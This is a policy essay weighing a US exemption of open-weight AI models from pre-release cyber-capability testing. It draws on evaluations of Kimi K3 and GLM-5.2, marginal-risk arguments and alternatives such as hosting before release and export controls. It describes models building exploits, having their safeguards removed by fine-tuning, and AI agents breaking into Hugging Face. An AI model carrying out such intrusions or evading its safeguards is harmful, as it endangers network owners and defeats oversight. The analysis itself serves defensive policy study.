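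Open-weight models are appealing partly because they are cheap to run. In UK AISI's tests, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far on the range, so the fairer comparison is on short tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 always solved. Those tasks cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, about a forty-fifth as much. An attacker trying thousands of poorly defended networks may care more about cost than about having the best model.

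Open-weight models can also do more serious work. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before users receive the update, so for a short time anyone can read the code and find the flaw. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. Defenders use these models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it.

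The NCSC didn't say how many attacks used open-weight models and how many used closed models through illegal resellers. The resold models may well have gone through government testing, so some of the rise could have happened even if every open-weight model had been tested. The timing is also uncertain. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities being found. This and the NCSC's statement can both be true if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses.

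Attackers active in September could already choose from GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which were all public before the exemption. So the report is good evidence that open-weight models carry real risk, but much weaker evidence that the exemption increased that risk. Showing an increase would require tracing attacks to a model whose developer would have kept it closed or submitted it for testing without the exemption.

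### What could show that the exemption caused a shift

Four months is too short a period to show the exemption's effect on release decisions. Developers plan and train models over many months, so most of what they published between August and early December was already under way before August. They also haven't seen a public text of the exemption, and officials have said they might remove it. Banks took about 20 months to react clearly to the leveraged lending guidance, even though that guidance was public.

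Simply counting releases before and after August also can't show whether developers published weights because of the exemption or for other reasons, such as Meta's wish to stand out from stronger competitors.

A better comparison would use American models below the framework's threshold. Their developers have no test to avoid, but they face many of the same customers and competitors as the developers of models above it. If the exemption influences decisions to release weights, the share of models with public weights should rise more among models above the threshold than among those below it.

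Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that developers published the weights of 2 in 10 models above the threshold before August and 4 in 10 afterwards, while the share for models below it rose from 6 in 10 to 7 in 10. The share would have risen by 20 percentage points for models above the threshold and by 10 for those below it. The 10-point rise common to both groups would be the general trend, and the other 10 points would be the estimated effect of the exemption. But with only ten models in each group, a single release changes the share by 10 points, so one decision by Meta could create or eliminate the entire estimated effect.

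Researchers would also need to know which models are above the threshold, but the benchmark is classified. They could use public cyber scores instead, but they would misclassify some models near the threshold. The comparison also assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is doubtful because the companies with the strongest models have the most to lose by giving them away.

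If officials extend the framework to open-weight models, researchers could compare each company's releases before and after the change. If a developer had been publishing the weights of its best models at launch and then began keeping them closed, that would be fairly strong evidence that it had been avoiding the test. But it might also have stopped because a newly required test found something dangerous, so researchers would need the test results as well as the release dates.

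## What are the strongest arguments for and against the exemption?

Developers' release decisions have changed little since August, so the dispute over the exemption is mainly about whether testing open-weight models before release would do enough good to justify the burden. The White House hasn't explained why it exempted these models. In Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the journalist Whizy Kim guessed that it did so because anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights and because officials want more American open models.

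National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross came closest to officially explaining the exemption on 4 August, the day companies saw the framework. Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open models to become the "preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He also valued them for giving start-ups access to advanced systems they couldn't otherwise get, and argued that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. That last argument doesn't explain the exemption, because it applies to closed models too, and officials offered to review those the same day.

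### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The main public statement in favour of open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on 24 July with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI signed later, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signers argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models cheaply, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools comparable to the attackers'. They concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they don't think prohibition is the right response.

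At the time, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Testing before release is a much milder measure than a ban. The letter's signers don't mention a government test, and they praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". Some of them may count a mandatory test among the "premature restrictions" they oppose, but a company could agree with the whole letter and still want the government to test open-weight models.

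Three days later Dario Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic. He opposed a ban on Chinese models because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", with an exemption for less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thought open weights might be riskier, but wanted to use test results to decide whether they were. The testing would have to include China to be effective, and he thought China might cooperate at least on biological weapons.

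Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, objected that Anthropic's demands amount to a ban on open weights. That depends on what a model has to do to pass the tests, which Amodei's post didn't specify. Probably no capable open-weight model would pass today if its safeguards had to survive fine-tuning by a determined attacker, but most would pass if only models that added a serious new danger failed.

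Both camps have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a mandatory test would slow its free competitors. Because Anthropic already submits models for testing, the requirement would also change less for it than for companies that don't. Amodei denied wanting to protect the business. His opposition to the ban on Chinese models supports that denial, because the ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competition in its home market.

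Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the industry letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to companies that run their own models, so it gains when more of them do. It would also lose sales under Amodei's separate proposal to stop selling powerful chips to China. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. Nvidia's and Anthropic's claims both need to be checked against independent evidence.

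### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a model explains how a virus spreads and a web search would give the same explanation, the model's answer carries almost no marginal risk, even if it looks alarming.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the added risk from open models. Researchers should describe the threat, establish how much risk already exists without open models, list current defences, look for evidence that open models increase the risk, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies the paper examined were incomplete by this standard.

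They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images, because people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper said that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline. The US framework tests for hacking ability, so ending the exemption wouldn't address these images.

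The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, took a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from other technology, and from weights already online. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government collect more. The exemption is consistent with the advice not to restrict open weights, but it removes one way to collect that evidence.

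The low rating for cyber risk depended on conditions that no longer fully hold. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models to find software flaws automatically. By late 2026, GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, and the NCSC had reported attackers using cheap open models. Kapoor and colleagues had also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Partners with early access to closed models still have that advantage, but a small company may have no better tools than its attackers.

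The added danger so far comes mostly from speed, scale and low cost. Martin reported that in the attacks the NCSC described, the agents' tools provided "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". Today's best open models therefore add considerable risk compared with what attackers had in 2024, because they make ordinary attacks cheap, but one more model of similar ability adds very little to the risk from weights already online.

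In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss small, partly because other open models were about as capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss on a test of practical biological knowledge. But OpenAI's researchers also warned that a series of releases could raise the danger step by step. If each new open model let attackers break into 3 per cent more of the world's company networks than the best earlier one did, each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but six releases would add 18 per cent.

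Supporters of the exemption can't cite a frontier model's low marginal risk as a reason not to test it, because someone has to test the model before its release to know how much risk it would add. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify intervening might appear only after a model had been released. Supporters can still argue that the developer's own test is enough, which may be true for some developers.

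### Testing weights that other people will change

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, made the fullest case for the exemption in the Washington Examiner. People fine-tune published weights, compress them and connect them to other software, producing thousands of variants. Oktenli argues that a federal test of the original model could be out of date within days but still give users a misleading impression of government approval.

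This is a good argument about safeguards. People routinely remove them, so it's not very useful to know that the original model refuses dangerous requests. The argument is weaker for ability, because if the original can break into a company network with its safeguards off, it will still be able to after release, whatever people do to their copies. A finding that it can't is less likely to hold, because fine-tuning might add the missing skill.

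Evaluators can partly deal with this by fine-tuning the model themselves before testing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, though its researchers acknowledged that their training data was limited in size and variety. Evaluators can also avoid giving false reassurance by reporting what they measured without calling the model safe, as UK AISI does.

Oktenli would rather have the government test systems in use, including their tools and permissions, because an agent with access to live networks can do more than a file in a repository. Such tests could catch accidents at companies that cooperate, but attackers won't submit their systems for testing. Oktenli's argument is therefore much stronger against certifying open-weight models than against measuring what they can do.

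### Publication can't be undone

Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the loss of control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should set a lower threshold for concern when a developer plans to publish the weights. The paper is about developers' own procedures rather than government tests, but its argument is more persuasive because three of its contributors work for Zhipu, which develops the GLM models and would bear the burden of such caution.

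Testing can be worth much more when a release is irreversible. Suppose a new model has a 2 per cent chance of enabling attacks that cost $500 million a month, and a test would catch half of these cases in time to prevent the harm. If the model is closed and its developer stops the attacks after two months, the expected harm without a test is $20 million (2% × 2 × $500 million), so the test is worth $10 million. If the weights are public and the attacks continue for 24 months, the expected harm is $240 million and the test is worth $120 million.

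Counting only the marginal risk lowers that figure. If another developer would have published an equally dangerous model six months later anyway, the first release adds only six months of attacks, and the test is worth $30 million. That is still three times its value for the closed model. These estimates assume that the developer acts on the result, which a voluntary framework can't guarantee.

Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify, so the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This could make the monthly harm smaller than in the example, although one skilled person could share a modified copy with everyone else. I still think irreversibility is the best argument against the exemption.

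### The burden on small developers

Oktenli also argues that large companies can handle months of legal and compliance work, while smaller American developers and research groups can't. Even a one-month wait for a test could hurt a start-up with one product. If it has $40 million left and spends $5 million a month, the wait would use up an eighth of its money.

A capability threshold would spare most small developers without exempting everyone who publishes weights. Amodei's proposal includes one, and the US framework already covers only "state-of-the-art" models. The exemption therefore adds little protection for a university or a start-up with a modest model. It mainly helps bigger developers such as Nvidia and Meta, and any start-up that reaches the frontier. Oktenli's own article concludes that "capability should trigger scrutiny", which supports a threshold more than a blanket exemption.

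Developers need to be able to tell where the threshold is, and a classified benchmark would probably make that harder for a small company without lobbyists than for Nvidia. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, described the process to Nolan as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune (2026) countered, correctly, that many industries thrive despite safety regulation, but companies in those industries can usually read the rules.

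### Competition with China

Oktenli thinks China would gain from any policy that made American open models slower or more expensive to release. The administration's AI Action Plan says leading American open models could become global standards. Hedlin argues that American open models could also improve safety, because the United States has an estimated 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity and many safety researchers. It could develop safeguards that are harder to remove and spread them through its open models. If it stopped releasing them, Hedlin argues, people elsewhere would rely on Chinese models that might be more dangerous.

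These are good reasons to build American open models, but they don't show that a month of testing would stop anyone from doing so. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 two months after promising them, so a 30-day review could have fit in between without delaying the release. A long queue for testing, or having to repeat the test for every small update, would be a more serious problem.

Hedlin also thinks the US and China could agree on safety standards more easily if both had open models at the frontier, because their commitments would be comparable. The exemption could make agreement harder, since American negotiators would be asking China to test open models when their own government doesn't.

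Critics also object to the exemption because of China. Nolan points out that it seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Joseph Hoefer replied that the framework is a "pre-release cooperation mechanism", and that whether to limit the use of Chinese models is a separate dispute over access and procurement.

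Hoefer has the better of this exchange, since ending the exemption wouldn't oblige Moonshot to send its next model to Washington.

### Inspection and defence

Oktenli also points to the benefits of outside inspection and local use, for example by operators of critical infrastructure. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Cairncross wants defenders to have AI "as quickly and at scale as possible". These benefits are real, but Kapoor and colleagues caution that publishing weights doesn't guarantee anyone will examine them, and that some research also needs the training data.

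Amodei disputes the letter's suggestion that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when it goes well. The outlook is better in software, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but many organisations are slow to install the fix.

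Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to compare the two sides. Keeping a model closed only delays people who can't get something equivalent. Well-resourced attackers might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, while ordinary defenders often can't. If an open model is equally useful to every group, releasing it adds this much to a group's expected capability after *t* years:

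added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is, and λ is the rate at which the group finds a substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline uses 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative, not measured. They imply the following chances that each group would have found a substitute if the model stayed closed.

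| Time the model stays closed | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 6% |
| 6 months | 38% | 30% |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% |

After a year, release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, because half the defenders would have had nothing comparable without it. But it helps opportunistic attackers most, because they would rarely have found a substitute. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that release is always better. Each of the four policies in the model, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions.

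The table also shows that a short test is very different from withholding a model indefinitely, since the attackers' advantage after one month is only about two percentage points. The benefits to defenders are a strong argument against banning open weights, but a much weaker one against waiting 30 days to publish them.

### Are closed models the more urgent problem?

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can contain them. Current open models aren't capable enough to start this process, and developers behind the frontier don't have the computing power for it. danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, wants regulators to stop frontier development and doesn't think that requires a ban on open weights.

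Tse and colleagues partly agree. They left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. But attackers don't need the best model to break into a poorly defended network. danielms' argument would be a good reason to test closed models first if evaluators were short of staff, but not to leave out open models when there is time to test both.

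In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander is neutral about open weights and sees no need to spend political effort on banning them now. He expects the best closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give people time to prepare for a dangerous open model.

Six months might be enough to fix many software flaws, but Amodei's example suggests that preparing for a new biological threat could take years. Officials can also use the lag between closed and open models to estimate roughly when they should start testing open models for a dangerous ability. Closed models made a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, so by Alexander's estimate, officials should have been ready to test open models for the same ability by about October.

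## Could testing after release or other measures cover the gap?

Evaluators can test an open-weight model without any framework because they can use whatever the developer puts online. UK AISI and CAISI did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The agencies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

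### The test of Kimi K3

One part of the test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a known flaw and tries to build a working attack from it. According to TechInformed, the benchmark grades progress on 16 measures, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other part was "The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Each model had ten attempts to complete it.

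| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full network attacks completed | None reported | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, so its entire score came from partial progress. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes the American models as unnamed, so outsiders can't tell which ones K3 trailed.

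The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. But one success in ten attempts is a very rough measure, consistent with a true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from building exploits or attacking the network. The agencies tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. For an ordinary attacker, K3 may therefore have been closer in usefulness to the American models than the scores suggest.

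The test probably missed some of what K3 could do. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the agencies ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. Without the weights, they presumably couldn't retrain K3 either, although an attacker could do so after release. UK AISI planned to test K3 again once the weights were out.

### What a warning can change

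The results showed that K3 was still well behind the best American models, at least at hacking, which corrected an impression that it had nearly caught up. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the launch had lowered stock prices because the American lead seemed to be shrinking. The results also gave companies with weak networks warning that a model able to attack them would soon be free to download.

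The agencies couldn't stop the release because neither had any power over Moonshot, which published the weights on schedule. The scores arguably gave little reason for delay, since several closed models were much better at hacking. But nobody could download those models, and K3 beat GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. If the results had been alarming, the agencies could have asked Moonshot to wait or warned the public, but a public warning would also have told attackers which model to download.

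Testing often starts later still. Zhipu released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later. By then anyone could have downloaded a copy. Waiting for the weights does let evaluators fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards without the developer's cooperation, and at no cost to the developer.

The findings also go out of date quickly. Three months after the K3 test, Moonshot announced a successor that was much better at hacking. Evaluators would have to repeat their tests on each important release to keep their warnings useful.

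### Measures that could act earlier or elsewhere

Testing after release does not remove a dangerous model from circulation. The main alternatives are to act before publication, control the equipment and services people need to run a model, or reduce the harm it can do.

| Measure | Does it bind foreign developers? | Cost to small developers | New way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing based on capability | Only if they want access to the US market | Low if the threshold is high | Publish a model just below the threshold |
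| Hosted access before weights | Not without a law, though Moonshot does it | Servers and a delay | Test one version and publish another |
| Antitrust safe harbour | No | None directly, but more free competition | Publish a weak model to keep the promise |
| Export controls on weights | Generally not if they build the model abroad | Licences and identity checks | Publish from another country |
| Duties on hosts | Indirectly, through companies that host their models | Mostly falls on small hosts | Use private hardware or a foreign host |
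| Repairing software first | No, but it doesn't need to | Staff time for repairs | Study the repairs to find the flaws |

### Testing based on capability

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government should test capable models regardless of how their developers release them. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from the same scrutiny just because Meta planned to publish its weights.

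MacCarthy would ban models that fail testing and make passing a condition of access to the American market. A ban could apply to Hugging Face and American cloud companies, but not to hosts abroad. Moonshot would have a reason to submit its models only to the extent that it values American customers. Criminals could still find copies elsewhere, though it would be harder.

A ban would affect legitimate users more. Chatham House warns that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would do the most harm to firms that can't afford the large American labs' fees. It cites an estimate from the investment firm A16Z that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* makes a similar argument about American start-ups.

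In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the Drupal web publishing project, proposes two conditions for blocking a release. The model must make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and blocking it must meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition favours acting before publication. Blocking an American model that exists only on its developer's servers could reduce the danger a lot, unless a foreign developer is about to publish an equivalent. Banning a Chinese model that people have already copied would reduce it much less.

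A capability threshold also gives a developer a reason to publish a model just below it and let other people train the model in the missing skill. Evaluators can partly prevent this by fine-tuning the model themselves before testing it against the threshold.

### What the US Constitution allows

A mandatory test would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially wary of prior restraints, which block publication instead of punishing it afterwards.

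It isn't clear that weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they mainly instruct machines, whereas programmers also use source code to express ideas to each other. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. But another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech". If so, restrictions would have to pass the courts' most demanding test.

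In the nearest precedent, from the 1990s, the creator of an encryption program called Snuffle challenged a rule that required a licence to publish it. A federal district court agreed that the software was speech, but Mark and Scher note that the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Even if weights are speech, Mark and Scher think a system for approving releases could survive if it had procedural safeguards. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, so a firm 30-day limit would help. The classified benchmark would be a problem because a developer would struggle to challenge a result it couldn't examine. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building in First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

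Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, so officials probably couldn't make the test compulsory on their own.

### Hosting a model before publishing it

Just Security recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks. One option is staged release, in which the developer offers a hosted version first and publishes the weights later. Until then, the developer can still cancel publication.

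Moonshot has twice put a model online 11 days before its weights were due, first K3 and then K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October with weights promised by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that until the weights were released, "open-weight" described an intention and outsiders couldn't check the company's figures. The July test shows that evaluators can still learn a good deal from a hosted model.

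Eleven days is short, though, at half the time between GLM-5.2's release and the date on CAISI's assessment, and about a third of the 30 days in the US order. Moonshot had also announced its publication dates in advance, which made a delay more awkward. A stage of 30 days or more would work better if the developer waited for the results before promising to release the weights.

The cost depends on whether the developer already runs a hosted service. Meta could sell access to Muse Spark 1.2 before publishing it, so it earned revenue during the wait. A university group without such a service would have to rent servers or find a partner. The group could avoid most of that expense by giving access only to evaluators.

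Evaluators also need to confirm that the published model is the one they tested. If they have the weights, they can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the published version. If they have only hosted access, they would have to repeat some tests after publication.

### An antitrust safe harbour

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes that Congress protect leading AI labs from antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The labs want this protection because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and they want to work together against security threats and the copying of their models.

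This would bring some open-weight models under outside testing without forcing anyone to take part. It would mainly affect labs that now keep their best models closed, and wouldn't cover Moonshot's releases or an American developer that didn't want the antitrust protection. It would probably also increase the number of open-weight models, so the safety benefit depends on how strict the evaluations are.

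The trade would also let a lab meet its promise with a model too weak to compete with its paid service. If failing the evaluation excused it from publishing, a lab that regretted the deal might not try hard to pass. Small developers wouldn't pay for any tests, but they would have to compete with free models from much richer companies.

A different kind of safe harbour could protect open-weight developers from some lawsuits if they let an outsider test their models first. Nvidia and Meta might find that attractive, but only if they faced a serious risk of being sued over what other people do with their models. The SAFE AI Act's liability provisions could create some of that risk.

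### Export controls

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Nobody can contain the distribution of a published file (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain*), so the file is a poor chokepoint. The American export rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, although a model's licence could affect whether it qualified (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025).

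The government could act before publication by requiring a licence for a particular model. Its June controls on Anthropic's closed models covered any foreign national, even inside the United States. Anthropic shut the models down because it couldn't check users' nationalities in real time. A small developer that posts weights on a public website would be even less able to check who downloads them.

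The legal basis for the June order was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Publishing weights looks more like an ordinary export because the file itself leaves the country, but restricting publication raises the free speech problem more directly.

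Restricting chip sales would make a model as large as K3 harder to run privately. Even compressed to half a byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so holding them takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. But an attacker could rent chips for a few hours or use a smaller model, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open.

Chip controls can also limit what foreign developers train, though companies may get around them. The Decoder reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) raises a broader objection, that the June controls were hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Controls on American open-weight models would face the same problem while Chinese developers keep publishing theirs.

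### Duties on hosts and deployers

Most people can't run a model as large as K3 themselves, so they use a hosting company. The host can watch for misuse, as the developer of a closed model does. Truth on the Market argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse.

Buytaert would assign duties according to what each party controls. Developers would test their models, repositories such as Hugging Face would verify where files came from, and companies building products would limit what the models can access. These limits mainly prevent accidents, because an attacker building their own system would leave them out.

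Monitoring by hosts does more against attackers, and an American host would have to do it even for a model whose developer ignores American rules. Like a border carbon charge, the requirement would apply where a foreign product reaches the market. Regulators should be able to find the large hosts, since K3's licence already requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

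Monitoring would intrude on legitimate users, many of whom chose open weights to keep their data private. It could also favour large hosts. A monitoring system that cost $2 million a year would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a host earning $1 billion, but 20 per cent for one earning $10 million. Exempting small hosts would solve that problem, but attackers could then move to them.

Attackers could also run a model on their own machines or use a host abroad. But the NCSC found that recent attackers were using cheap models to exploit ordinary weaknesses. Some of them would probably not set up their own hardware, and a host that noticed them could at least make their attacks slower and more expensive.

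### Repairing software before open models catch up

UK AISI describes the capability lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up. This works against open-weight models from any country and doesn't require their developers to cooperate.

Whether the lag is long enough depends on how quickly developers fix flaws and organisations install the fixes. Suppose a new closed model finds 1,000 serious flaws and software developers can fix 150 a month. After four months, the short end of UK AISI's estimate, they would have fixed 600, leaving 400 for the first open-weight model that could find them. After seven months they would have fixed them all, but organisations would still have to install the fixes. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw is, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed,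 so organisations need to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw.

Biological risks need different defences. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that someone trying to make a weapon also needs expertise, a laboratory and materials, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States requires of its own developers. One obstacle it lists is synthesis screening, where companies that make DNA to order check what customers are asking for. Screening works the same way whether customers got help from an open model, a closed one or a textbook, but they can avoid it by finding a supplier that doesn't check.
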